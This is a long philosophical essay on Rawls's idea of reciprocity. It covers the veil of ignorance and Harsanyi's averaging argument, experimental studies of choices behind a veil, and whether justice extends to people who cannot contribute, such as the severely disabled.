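*Reciprocity* (2014), an entry in Mandle and Reidy's reference work, gives Rawls's formula from *Political Liberalism*, which is that everyone who takes part in cooperation and does their share must benefit compared with a suitable benchmark. The benchmark is equality under reciprocity and people's existing situation under mutual advantage. A companion entry, *Advantage, mutual vs. reciprocal* (2015), adds that terms can be fair even if a citizen could have got more by hard bargaining.

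The change matters most where property is already very unequal. If the law breaks up a thousand-acre estate, the owner loses, so the reform fails a test that measures gains from present holdings. It may pass a test that measures them from equal shares, because the owner may still have more than an equal share.

The case of A and B shows how the new benchmark works and which questions it leaves open. Without an agreement, A gets 50 and B gets 10. Suppose each would have 20 if they divided everything equally before they began to cooperate. Their total would be 40 instead of 60 because A would not work as hard if he had to share the proceeds.

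| | A gets | B gets | A's gain over 20 | B's gain over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Y | 72 | 40 | 52 | 20 |
| Z | 45 | 45 | 25 | 25 |

A can no longer object that Z leaves him 5 below the 50 he would have on his own, because that 50 does not count. The benchmark also protects B from an arrangement that gives A 95 and B 15, which would benefit both men compared with no agreement but leave B below an equal share. However, X, Y and Z all meet the benchmark, so a fair baseline removes A's veto over Z without giving anyone a reason to choose Z over X.

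Rawls recognised in 1971 that mutual gain allows many different arrangements. *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness* (Lloyd, 2025) quotes the passage, in which he says that one makes the principle determinate by taking the standpoint of the least advantaged. He also wrote, in a passage that Otsuka quotes, that it does not matter whether the initial position of equality can be identified, since the difference principle depends only on how the worst-off fare. When Rawls later called the principle one of reciprocity, he therefore needed to explain why reciprocity favours the worst-off over everyone else.

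### Rawls's path from equality

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls imagines a society with two groups, one more advantaged than the other. If the government taxes high earnings so heavily that everyone ends up with the same income, people have little reason to train or work hard, and there is little income to share. As the government lowers the tax, both groups gain at first. Eventually the less advantaged group reaches the highest income it can have under any tax rate. If the tax falls further, the more advantaged gain and the less advantaged lose.

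Rawls has the parties follow this path from equality. They agree to every step that benefits both groups, and they stop where the groups' interests begin to conflict. The difference principle selects the same stopping point. In the example, A and B begin with 20 each and both gain 25 by moving to Z. If they moved on to Y, A would gain another 27 but B would lose 5, so they stay at Z.

In a draft he presented at New York University in August 2025, Otsuka argues that this result depends on the order in which the parties consider their options. A and B could first compare 20 each with X, which would also benefit both. If they then treated X as their new benchmark, they would have to stop there, because A would lose 18 by moving to Y and 45 by moving to Z. Rawls reaches Z first because he considers high taxes before low ones. Otsuka sees no reason for that order, since a society can choose any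 tax rate without first passing through the higher ones.

Otsuka considers the defence that Rawls's stopping point is the only efficient tax rate that leaves both groups better off than every wasteful rate does. A rate is wasteful if another rate would make both groups better off. But nobody proposes staying at a wasteful rate, so this is no advantage over a serious rival such as X. Otsuka's criticism seems right. Rawls's argument has the form of a negotiation in stages, and he gives no reason for the order of the stages.

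The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick had already asked why reciprocity should favour one side. He imagined the less talented offering to cooperate only if they got as much as possible, and then the talented making the same demand. In the example, B would insist on Z and A on X, and each could point out that the other would still get more than 20. Rawls had argued in *A Theory of Justice* that giving weight to further gains for people whom luck has already favoured favours them twice. That is a reason to prefer Z, but it depends on luck being undeserved, not on whether both sides benefit.

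### What the less advantaged could reject

Rawls also defended the difference principle against restricted utility, which he regarded as its strongest rival. This rule maximises average income as long as nobody falls below a decent minimum. With a minimum of 30, the rule selects Y, and with a minimum of 25 or lower, it selects X. Rawls objects that restricted utility requires the less advantaged to accept less over their whole lives so that people who already have more can have still more, which he calls an extreme demand.

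He also states the idea as a condition that the better-off must not be better off to the detriment of the worse-off. Neither X nor Y meets this condition, because B could have 45. The condition does not always require equality, since it would allow W, which gives A 70 and B 50, if W were available.

Otsuka finds this argument much better than the one about the path. He thinks Rawls conflated two ideas of reciprocity: mutual gain from equality, and terms that nobody can reasonably reject once people compare their claims in pairs. Only the second favours the difference principle, and it is close to Scanlon's test. Rawls said that he relied on the kind of motive Scanlon describes.

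Otsuka uses a case from Thomas Nagel to show how comparing claims differs from choosing behind a veil. A family with two children, one healthy and one disabled, can move to the city or to a suburb. The numbers represent how well each child's life would go.

| | Healthy child | Disabled child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 6 |

The suburb has the higher total, but Otsuka thinks the family should choose the city, because the disabled child has a stronger claim. He then imagines a family with only one child, who has an even chance of being healthy or disabled. The child's expected well-being is 15 in the city and 15.5 in the suburb, and nobody else is worse off if the gamble goes badly, so this family should choose the suburb. Otsuka thinks that a self-interested chooser behind a veil treats the two-child case like the one-child case, and so ignores the complaint that one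 child would have against the other's gain.

This explains why someone might reject X even though both men gain from it and it has the highest average, but it is not enough to establish the difference principle. Suppose A and B must choose between W and V, which gives A 95 and B 47. The difference principle selects W, so A gives up 25 for B to gain 3. Otsuka would ask what could justify giving still more to the man who is already ahead. A might answer that B is comfortable on 47 and would hardly notice the difference, and Scanlon's way of weighing complaints would support him.

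Otsuka adds that Rawls's condition works only if the same people are worse off under every arrangement. Cohen's example of the discontented miner shows why this matters, because the miner is in the worst-off group under one scheme but would have done better under another. Otsuka concludes that a sound defence of the principle must compare how well each person does with how well that person could have done. Rawls preferred to compare social positions, regardless of who holds them.

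If Otsuka is right, Rawls's theory gets its motive from reciprocity but needs something like justice as impartiality to choose among X, Y and Z. Barry would have welcomed this conclusion, because he held that Rawls's principles do not come from a bargain.

### Returning like for like

By 1995, Barry had added reciprocity to his classification as a third kind of theory. According to Lister, Barry replied to Gibbard that people who value reciprocity for its own sake, and measure gains from a fair baseline, are still returning like for like. They can therefore exclude anyone who has nothing to offer them, including people with severe disabilities.

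A duty to return like for like is also vague, because people disagree about what counts as a return. *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable* (1996), which argues for keeping all three kinds of theory, recounts how a political journalist announced in 1985 that a new mood of reciprocity was spreading through America. He meant that people on welfare should do community service. In Britain at the time, someone who wanted companies to give shares to their ordinary employees could have appealed to the same idea.

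Lister accepts that such a duty cannot be the basis of distributive justice. *A centralidade da reciprocidade em Rawls* (Moura and Cipriani, 2026) summarises a later article in which he argues that people need a conception of justice to know what counts as a benefit and what they owe in return for it. He therefore reformulates reciprocity without the idea of repayment. He argues that a duty to share fairly depends on what others are willing to do because the point of sharing is to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals.

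If A shares the product of their joint work fairly with B, he acknowledges B as an equal. If B would do the same for him, each confirms the other's recognition. But if B would take everything he could in A's place, A's generosity alone cannot create this mutual recognition. Lister concludes that A's duty to share depends on a reasonable assurance that B will do his part if he can. Someone who cannot contribute shows no disrespect by not contributing, so the condition does not exclude him in the way Barry feared.

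Other duties do not depend on reciprocity. One may not torture a torturer for some small benefit, even though he would have done the same, and one must pull a drowning man out of a river even if he would have walked past. In these cases a life or terrible suffering is at stake, whatever the relationship between the people involved. Lister thinks an inequality between two people who both live comfortably is different. It matters because of what they express by creating it when they divide the benefits of working together.

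Luck egalitarians will not accept this, because they think it unjust in itself for some people to have less than others through bad luck. On their view, A does some good by sharing with B even if B would never share with him, because sharing reduces unfair inequality. Lister's argument explains why someone who cares about equal relationships, and does not object to unequal holdings as such, can make fair sharing conditional on reciprocity without being selfish, but it does not refute luck egalitarianism.

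He also has to explain why a society of people who want to share would need to force anyone to pay taxes. His answer is that such people may still doubt one another. In the harvest example, each woman valued an exchange of help at 2 and getting help without returning it at 3. Suppose each dislikes cheating so much that the 3 falls to 1.5. Each now does best by helping if the other will help, and by staying home if the other will not. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a village, the two can settle this by talking. In a large society, people do not know what strangers will do, or even what strangers think a fair share is, so they need public rules and some enforcement to reassure them.

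Lister's account also changes whose conduct matters. He says a rich country cannot excuse refusing to share with poor ones by pointing to other rich countries that refuse. It has to ask whether the poor countries would share if the positions were reversed. By the same reasoning, a rich woman could not stop paying her taxes because other rich people evade theirs. Yet Rawls wrote that each person's willingness to contribute depends on the contributions of others, and on a natural reading those others include the evaders. Lister's version is more demanding and seems more attractive, but it is further from the ordinary motive Rawls was describing.

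Moura and Cipriani go further and argue that reciprocity belongs to Rawls's concept of justice. They rely on his essay "Justice as Reciprocity", which he wrote in 1959 and published in 1971. There he says justice means removing arbitrary distinctions and striking a proper balance between competing claims. On their reading, a distinction is arbitrary if people cannot justify it to everyone who takes part in the practice. This test applies even to practices that nobody can choose to leave, such as a system of property or slavery, because people can still ask which principles they would all acknowledge.

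This makes reciprocity much less like trade but harder to distinguish from impartiality, since Barry also wanted rules that people could justify to everyone. Otsuka, in *Fair Terms of Social Cooperation Among Equals*, resists Lister's kind of reading for a different reason. He thinks the most fundamental idea in Rawls is a fair system of cooperation, which is more basic than equal relationships or the removal of bad luck. His example is young workers who have reason to agree on a collective pension because they do not know how long they will live in retirement.

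### Self-interest inside a just society

It is unclear how far citizens committed to fair cooperation may pursue their own interests at work. Cohen thought that people who really accepted the difference principle would not demand extra pay for using their talents. Lloyd disagrees, arguing that virtuous citizens of Rawls's just society may choose their jobs and investments for self-interested reasons.

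She uses "self-interest" broadly, to cover anything a person values, including the survival of wild elephants. One of her examples is Zelda, a nightclub singer whose performances bring the waiters larger tips. Zelda does her church's bookkeeping for free and will take extra shifts only if they pay enough for the church to hire a bookkeeper. She is holding out for more money, but it would be odd to compare her to a kidnapper demanding a ransom, as Cohen's argument suggests we should.

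Lloyd first answers Cohen by applying the difference principle, as he does, to particular people at a particular time. She points out that Rawls called it a principle of mutual benefit. If Zelda's extra pay only covers her extra childcare, the waiters gain and she does not, so the benefit is not mutual. On this view, the principle may require incentives.

This argument seems to use the wrong baseline, because Lloyd measures Zelda's gain from what she has now, while Rawls measures it from equal division. If Zelda already earns more than an equal share would give her, she benefits in Rawls's sense even if the extra shifts add nothing. Cohen could also repeat his proposal that A do the extra work for equal pay, which would give both men 60. Both would gain compared with 20 each and compared with Z.

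Lloyd's main argument does not depend on that baseline. She argues that the difference principle applies to how a society's institutions fit together over generations, not to particular people's incomes, and that it concerns the lifetime prospects attached to different social positions. Rawls thought that the background conditions of a fair society could decay even if everyone behaved scrupulously. Parents who leave money to their children, for example, cannot work out how all the bequests in the country will together affect the next generation, so that problem has to be dealt with through inheritance law. Lloyd concludes that citizens who support just institutions do not also have to aim at helping the worst-off whenever they make an economic choice.

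That is a good reply to anyone who expects a singer to calculate how her shifts will affect the poor over several decades. It is weaker against a more modest demand that Lister takes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. She thinks that someone who believes racism is wrong must not use an employer's prejudice to bargain for a higher wage, even if fighting racism is not his main aim in life. Likewise, she thinks that someone who regards talent as undeserved must not treat his own scarce talent as a reason for higher pay. He can meet this demand without predicting anything about the economy.

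Lloyd thinks the question of how much a person may demand is irrelevant, because it wrongly applies the difference principle to individuals. But what individuals demand can affect which institutions are possible. If people in A's position will do extra work for 70, a government can choose W, which gives B 50. If they all refuse to do it for less than 95, W is no longer available, and the best option for B is V, which gives him 47. The difference principle then approves V, although B has less only because people in A's position demanded more.

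A citizen with Gibbard's motive might accept 70 if others with similar talents did. He can be fairly confident that they pay their taxes, because the law makes them. He has no such assurance about the salaries they ask for, so he may bargain as hard as he expects them to.

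## Whether a veil of ignorance turns self-interest into impartiality

A can hold out for high pay only because he knows his talent is scarce. Behind the veil of ignorance he might turn out to be B, so Rawls thought that disinterest combined with ignorance would have much the same effect as benevolence. Rawls may have meant that the parties would choose what benevolent people choose, or only that they could not overlook anyone. Harsanyi's argument helps distinguish these claims.

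### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi made his argument in the 1950s, well before Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*. He distinguished people's personal preferences, which may favour themselves and their families, from the preferences they have when they judge impartially. He thought that someone judging impartially between two societies should choose as if he had an equal chance of occupying each position in whichever society he chose.

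In a society of n people whose lives have utilities u₁ to uₙ, each position then has a probability of 1/n. The chooser's expected utility is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is also the average utility of the society. A chooser who wants the best prospects for himself therefore picks the society with the highest average, even if he cares about nobody else.

If we treat income as utility, he picks X, which has the highest average. A sympathetic spectator who adds up everyone's gains also picks X, because it has the highest total. The two choices always agree when the number of people is fixed, since the total is the average multiplied by that number. In Harsanyi's version, ignorance therefore turns self-interest into the spectator's benevolence. This is a problem for Rawls, who thought the spectator ignored the differences between people and so needs parties who consider everyone without adding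 up their gains.

However, an extra unit of income usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. Economists often represent this with the logarithm of income, which rises by the same amount each time income doubles. On that scale, an increase from 25 to 50 is worth as much as an increase from 50 to 100.

| | Average income | Average logarithm of income | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 57.5 | 3.86 | 25 |
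| Y | 56 | 3.98 | 40 |
| Z | 45 | 3.81 | 45 |

Logarithms select Y, and of these three rules only maximin selects Z. An extremely cautious person could also choose Z. Suppose he would accept a guaranteed 12 per cent rise in income instead of a coin toss that would either double his income or leave it unchanged. If he is equally cautious at every level of income, he prefers Z to Y. But even he would abandon the difference principle if a tiny loss for B allowed a large gain for A. A self-interested chooser would have to be infinitely averse to risk to follow the principle in every case.

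Harsanyi's chooser maximises average utility whether he measures utility by income or by its logarithm. He may use the logarithm because extra income benefits people less when they already have plenty. A benevolent observer would count that too, and would also choose Y. But the chooser may also use it because he dislikes gambling. That should not matter to the observer, because A and B both exist and he is not gambling on being either of them. If one veiled chooser loves risk and another hates it, they can agree about everything in A's and B's lives and still recommend different incomes for B. The veil prevents both choosers from favouring themselves, but it makes B's income depend on the chooser's attitude to risk.

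Rawls tries to prevent this by hiding from the parties their attitudes to risk and any basis for estimating their chances. He then argues that maximin is the rational rule for anyone in that position. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* instead attributes Rawls's result to pessimism, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion (a dislike of not knowing the odds), and classes all three as cognitive biases. "Bias" seems too strong a word when a bad outcome means losing one's freedom of conscience for life, but is more plausible when the choice is between 40 and 45.

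Rawls also doubted that Harsanyi's average made sense. A chooser who does not know his own aims would have to judge A's life by A's aims and B's life by B's, then combine the scores into an average that reflects no single person's outlook. This is a problem for averaging well-being, but the parties could still average primary goods such as income.

### Prudence and the person who loses

Suppose a party chooses X and, when the veil lifts, learns that it represents B, who gets 25. If B complains, A can tell him that B would have taken the same gamble had he not known who he was.

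Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), explained why this is a poor answer. He distinguished what is in a person's interest before the facts are known from what is actually in his interest. Betting on a horse at good odds can be sensible even if the horse then loses. Suppose a man who did not know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have accepted $100 on Monday does not make it fair for a court to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday.

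Dworkin made this argument against Rawls's own principles, and A could make it against Z. A would have chosen Z only because he did not know about his talent, and now he does. A defender of Rawls can reply that A should not use this knowledge when he thinks about justice, so taking it away does not wrong him.

Dworkin argued that ignorance not only stops people from proposing rules that favour themselves but also changes what is prudent, because a guaranteed minimum looks more attractive to someone who cannot tell where he will end up. The parties' fear of ending up at the bottom does not make a rule unfair, and we can reject a plainly unfair rule without consulting them.

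Scanlon thought that asking what a self-interested person would choose in ignorance differs from asking what each person could reasonably reject. Nagel had raised some of Dworkin's points in a review of Rawls. In a later essay on equality, he proposed that an impartial person should take up each point of view separately and look for the outcome that is least unacceptable to whoever finds it most unacceptable.

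A larger society shows the difference more clearly. Suppose a rule gives 999 people one unit each and takes 500 units from one other person. A veiled chooser can expect to gain about half a unit, so he accepts the rule, mainly because he will probably not be the loser. Someone concerned about the loser cannot discount the loss as improbable, because someone is certain to suffer it even though the chooser has only one chance in a thousand of being that person. A benevolent observer who only adds up gains and losses would also accept the rule, so the objection applies to him as well.

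Rawls answers this example by requiring the parties to choose principles they could keep whoever they turned out to be. He called the difficulty of keeping them the "strains of commitment". The parties therefore cannot simply multiply the loss of 500 by one in a thousand. They must ask whether they could live as the person who bears that loss and still support the rule. This requirement brings prudence much closer to concern for each individual, and it works well if the loss means slavery or the suppression of someone's religion. It gives less support to the difference principle, because B could probably honour an agreement that gave him 40 as easily as one that gave him 45.

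Rawls could also say that the principles are meant to be fair because of the parties' situation, not their prudence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if the parties are fairly situated and take all the relevant information into account, the fairness of their situation carries over to the principles they choose. Dividing a cake can work this way. When one child cuts and the other chooses first, the cutter may make the slices equal purely out of greed, and the division is still fair.

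Rawls used dividing a cake as an example of a procedure whose result people can check, because they already know that equal slices are fair. They have no such check on the original position. Harsanyi's chooser and Rawls's parties are both unable to favour themselves, yet they choose different principles. Deciding between them depends on how much the parties should know about their chances and how cautious they should be, and impartiality alone can't settle those questions.

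### Okin's reading

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin agreed in 1989 that the veil changes what self-interest amounts to, but she drew nearly the opposite conclusion about motives. She thought Rawls's talk of rational choice hid what the veil demands of people. Someone who does not know who he is has to think from the position of everybody in turn, including people whose lives are very unlike his own, rather than as nobody in particular. Okin concluded that this takes strong empathy and a willingness to listen carefully to others, and that the parties must in effect care about everyone.

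She seems right about the reader who uses the original position. A well-paid man can write down that B gets 25 without knowing what it is like to choose between heating and medicine. If he has never thought about how pregnancy affects a woman's chances at work, he may approve rules he would reject if he had.

However, a party can understand people without caring about them, as a confidence trickster may understand his victims extremely well. A party that imagines B's life in detail may still be interested only in what that life would be like if it were B. Okin could answer that the party might be anyone, so its self-interest already covers the whole society. That is true, but the party still has to combine all these points of view into one choice, and caring about everyone does not determine whether it should add up their gains or give priority to the worst-off. Rawls assumed disinterest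 partly to avoid this difficulty, which Okin's reading brings back.

Rawls could accept most of her argument by distinguishing the reader from the party in the original position. The reader needs empathy to give the party the accurate information it needs about every social position, but the party itself can remain as disinterested as Rawls says.

### Groups choosing incomes

Philosophers disagree about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, so researchers have run experiments. No experiment can make people forget who they are, but participants can choose a rule before they learn how it will affect them. To learn why they chose it, an experimenter has to change either their own risk or the presence of other people while keeping everything else the same.

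Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested Rawls's prediction that people would agree unanimously on the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, reported on 98 such experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic version, five students learned about four principles and passed a test on them. The principles were to maximize the minimum income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

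The students then discussed the principles, usually for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted their principle and gave each student a random place in it. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Every group that could talk for as long as it liked reached agreement. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but they had to vote after five minutes. Of the 81 groups whose choices the researchers counted, only one chose the highest minimum income and ten chose the highest average. About three in four chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, which Rawls called restricted utility. The North American groups set the minimum, on average, slightly above a poverty level of $10,000 a year.

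The transcripts suggest several motives. One student liked the guarantee because "you're not going to walk away empty". Others did not want people to starve, worried that poverty would lead to crime, or thought that high taxes would stop people from working hard. In most sessions the instructions also described the task as one about justice, which may have encouraged students to talk about it. Since the students were choosing for themselves and the rest of the group, we cannot tell from the votes how far prudence or fairness motivated them. The votes do count against the prediction that people behind a veil will choose maximin, although Frohlich and Oppenheimer admitted that small payments were not equivalent to a lifetime's income.

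### The same gamble with and without another person

In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, Hörisch (2008) did separate the two motives. In the experiment, 167 students at Mannheim decided how to divide 12 units of money between two roles. One role started with all 12 units, and each unit moved to the other role shrank by half. Moving nothing left 12 and 0, while moving eight units left 4 and 4, which reduced the total by a third.

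Every student made this decision in two of three situations. In the first, the students knew they had the richer role and another person had the poorer one. In the second, they had an even chance of either role, and another person got the other role. In the third, they had the same even chance, but nobody filled the other role, so the experimenter kept the money assigned to it. Students who only wanted to protect themselves would make the same choice in the second and third situations, so if they moved more money when another person was affected, caution could not explain the difference.

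| Average units moved | Richer role known | Veil, with another person | Same gamble, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.61 | 3.48 | 3.07 |
| Men | 0.76 | 2.81 | 2.72 |
| Women | 2.37 | 5.00 | 3.69 |

The students moved more than twice as much behind the veil as when they knew they had the richer role. But they moved nearly as much in the gamble that affected nobody else, so most of what they moved behind the veil looks like insurance. On average, men moved almost the same amount whether or not another person was involved. Women moved noticeably more when another person was involved, which Hörisch attributes to a concern for equality. Only 40 women chose behind the veil, so this difference between the sexes may not hold elsewhere.

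Few students chose full equality, the maximin choice, with about 14 per cent doing so behind the veil and 4 per cent alone. Hörisch points out that someone who dislikes inequality can favour the difference principle without being infinitely averse to risk. In the published version of the paper, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) concluded that many people are moved by both caution and a concern for equality. This finding counters the utilitarian objection that the difference principle is absurdly cautious, but it does not help Rawls's derivation, because a party that dislikes inequality for its own sake is no longer mutually disinterested.

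Hörisch takes Harsanyi to assume that people are risk-neutral and so would have moved nothing in the gamble alone, but 68 per cent moved something. Harsanyi can accept this result, because his argument concerns average utility and allows people to be cautious about money. It is harder for him to explain why some participants changed their choice when another person was involved, since the chance of being in each role stayed the same. Heufer, Shachat and Xu, in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, refined the comparison by giving people a matching set of investments and divisions of wealth. Each investment offers a participant the same prospects as the matching division, so any difference between the two choices reflects how that participant feels about other people's shares.

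Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) compared participants behind a veil of ignorance, who would receive one of the shares, with impartial observers, who had nothing to gain or lose. The observers proposed significantly more equal divisions, and the participants' attitudes to risk seemed to explain the difference. This bears directly on Rawls's claim that disinterest and ignorance can replace benevolence, because people with a stake in the outcome chose differently from impartial observers even behind the veil.

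### The greater number and the worst-off

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested whether reasoning behind a veil affects what people do afterwards. They ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Some participants first considered a dilemma as if they did not know which person in it they would be, and then everyone judged the ordinary version.

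In one experiment, participants could give $200 to an American charity that would cure one person of blindness or to an Indian charity that would cure two. Marketplace's *Want to be fair try ignorance* (2020) explains that those behind the veil first imagined having a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians. They were then more likely to give the money to the Indian charity. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts towards helping more people in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a question about self-driving cars.

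Behind this veil, a selfish person would choose the Indian charity because it doubles his chance of being cured, while an impartial person would choose it because it cures twice as many people. We therefore can't tell from this choice whether participants were being prudent or fair. The later donation is more informative because they no longer had anything to gain from it. Huang and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations, including that participants had simply been thinking about probabilities or taking someone else's perspective. Imagining a prudent choice seems to have led people to make a more impartial one.

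The experiments do not favour Harsanyi over Rawls, because maximin does not rank the options in the charity case. Someone stays blind whichever charity gets the money, so the worst outcome is the same.

Huang, Bernhard and colleagues later asked participants which patients hospitals should save if there were too few ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic (*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*). Older participants generally opposed giving priority to the young, but favoured it when they imagined not knowing their own age. This is strong evidence that a veil can remove bias, but it does not show why people then favoured the young. A prudent person who did not know his age would also favour them, because the young have more years to lose.

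In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind recruited 2,508 people for five studies of a tree-harvesting game. Each participant worked one of four fields, some with many more trees than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow, either helping the players in the worst fields or collecting as many trees as possible. Collecting the most trees meant helping players who already had good fields. Some participants knew their field when they chose, while others did not.

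In four of the five studies, veiled participants chose to help the worst-off more often than participants who knew their field. In the larger of the two studies with the basic game, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices and counted how many mentioned fairness or equality. In the first study, these mentions accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in veiled choices on their measure, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. The researchers concluded that fairness mattered more than caution.

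That conclusion is less secure than the figures make it appear, because participants explained their choices after making them and seeing the results. Someone who wanted to protect himself could describe the safe choice as the fair one. One participant's explanation could reflect either self-protection or concern for fairness: because they did not know which field to expect, they wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone".

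Two studies come closer to separating the motives. In one, the researchers told participants that the other players were computer programs. Nobody else could gain, but veiled participants were still more likely to help the worst-off, which suggests that caution played a part. In the other, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil no longer had a clear effect. Participants could still see the possible harvests in bar charts, so a purely prudent person should have chosen as before. But each study had only about 250 participants, too few to settle the matter.

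The researchers then gave participants a new field at random and asked what they would choose in another round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited from it, now had a good field and would gain by switching to the other principle. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. A wish to be consistent does not explain the difference, because most people who had chosen to collect the most trees switched when they moved to a poor field, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil. When participants knew that the other players were programs, the veil did not make them significantly more likely to keep to their choice.

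## Who is owed justice under each motive

Behind a veil of ignorance, a self-interested chooser considers other people because he might turn out to be one of them. He has no such reason to consider anyone he knows he cannot be. A bargainer considers only the people he needs or fears. Suppose a third person, C, lives near A and B, produces nothing, and cannot hurt anyone. A and B have settled on Y, which gives them 72 and 40, and they could use part of this to support C.

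| | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Y, with nothing for C | 72 | 40 | 0 |
| Y, with support for C | 60 | 32 | 20 |

If A and B care only about their own ends, they will give C nothing, because they can work together without his consent and so have no reason to let him bargain. If he were one of the bargainers, Nash's rule would give him a share, because it maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which is zero when anyone gains nothing.

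A chooser who might be any of the three has one chance in three of being C. Supporting C leaves the average income unchanged, so even a slightly cautious chooser would prefer it, as would one who follows maximin. Scanlon's choosers would also support C, since he can object that he will starve, while the others can object only that they will have 12 and 8 less. It is unclear what Gibbard's motive implies, because someone committed to treating well those who treat him well may not know what to do about a person who can do him neither good nor harm.

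### Weakness and the circumstances of justice

Hume considered a case much like C's, in which rational creatures live among human beings but are too weak ever to make anyone feel their resentment. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, quotes his view that humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could have no right to property.

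Barry attacked this view in a 1978 essay. *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice* (Brandstedt 2015) describes one of his examples, Red Cloud, a Sioux chief who asked the white settlers for justice. A follower of Hume would have to tell Red Cloud that he was mistaken to speak of justice, because the settlers had rifles and the Sioux had bows and arrows. By the same reasoning, Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa would not count as unjust, because their victims were too weak for questions of justice to arise. Hume could condemn the settlers as inhumane, but that would not give Red Cloud a right to his land.

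Barry also denied that justice requires moderate scarcity or limited generosity. When a hospital has too few beds, its staff can allocate them fairly or unfairly. Perfectly benevolent people could treat someone unjustly, for instance by sacrificing him to raise total happiness. Barry agreed with Hume only that people have no use for justice when there is plenty of everything.

Barry thought that Hume had explained a good deal about how people behave. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), a section of *Theories of Justice*, he says that Hume's theory accounts for the slaughter of defeated enemies, the near extermination of native peoples and the treatment of animals. In his view, the theory describes when moral rules will restrain the strong, but not whom the strong have wronged.

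### Severely disabled people

The philosopher Allen Buchanan made a similar point about disability in 1990. According to Lister, Buchanan called the bargaining view "justice as self-interested reciprocity" and concluded that it gives people who cannot contribute a claim only to charity. Gauthier accepted this consequence. In a passage Stark quotes, he says that people whose care lowers the average level of well-being are "not party to the moral relationships" that his theory supports. He made an exception for old people, who have earned their benefits through earlier work. Hobbes had avoided the problem by claiming that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help. Stark points out that this is false of young children and many severely impaired people.

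Rawls's theory also leaves such people out, but for a different reason. Rawls tells the parties that everyone they represent can cooperate fully over a complete life, so they know that they cannot be C. He sets aside severe and permanent disabilities "for the time being" to get a clear view of what free and equal citizens who work together owe one another. Stark argues that the veil alone would protect such people, because a party that does not know its talents does not know whether it can work, and so must consider what would happen to it if it could not.

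Unlike in Gauthier's theory, then, mutual disinterest alone does not exclude C. It still contributes, because the parties would consider C if they cared about people they did not represent. Letting the parties represent C would bring him back, and so would giving them some concern for him. Critics and defenders of Rawls have tried both remedies, for disabled people and for others his theory leaves out.

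Stark defends Rawls's decision. The difference principle does not cover C, so other principles of justice may still apply to him. She thinks a society can consistently treat differences in talent as irrelevant to pay while treating inability to work as relevant to what a person should get. A truck driver has no right to institutions that reward driving more than childcare, but someone who depends on others may have a right to institutions that recognise his needs.

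However, a society cannot easily settle A's and B's shares first and C's afterwards. Any support for C has to come from what A and B produce, so their shares remain provisional until the society decides how much C should get. Rawls's simplification makes the question clearer but may lead to the wrong answer.

Martha Nussbaum objected to more than this simplification in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Rawls ties justice to the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Lister reports that Nussbaum thought this seemed to exclude people with serious mental impairments even if one ignored contributions altogether. Freeman replied that Rawls had called these capacities sufficient for a claim to justice, not necessary. That is correct, but Lister notes that Rawls's reason was practical. Rawls thought withholding justice from people who lacked the capacities would be unwise because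 the risk to just institutions would be too great.

Rawls's principles may cover disabled people and still give them too little. The difference principle measures how well off people are by goods such as income. If two people each have an income of 40, but one has to spend 15 on a wheelchair and a helper, they are equally well off on this measure. But if Rawls counted physical abilities as well as income, society might have to spend almost everything it had on tiny improvements for the most disabled person.

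Freeman's solution is to add an insurance scheme, taken from Dworkin, when legislators apply the principles. Legislators ask how much cover people would buy against disability if everyone had the same money and faced the same risk, then tax and spend accordingly. This limits spending, because nobody would put their whole income into insurance. It also brings back a kind of veil of ignorance, since the imaginary buyers do not know who will be disabled. But prudent buyers might insure heavily against losing a leg and lightly against a condition that money can do little to relieve, so the scheme could give least to some of the worst off.

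Jonathan Quong relies on a duty to help people in distress, which does not depend on any contract. One person cannot provide lifelong care for everyone who needs it, so the state may make all citizens do their part. Under this proposal, C gets his 20, and A may not refuse to pay. Lister objects that without the duty to aid, C would have no claim to a share. He thinks remedies like Quong's and Freeman's will look improvised as long as the basic principles apply only to people who contribute.

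On Lister's own account, people who cannot contribute keep their claim to a share. He adds that justice requires services and adaptations that let disabled people take part in social life, because otherwise they will repeatedly depend on the goodwill of whoever happens to be helping them. A ramp or a paid assistant can therefore be a matter of justice even if it never pays for itself.

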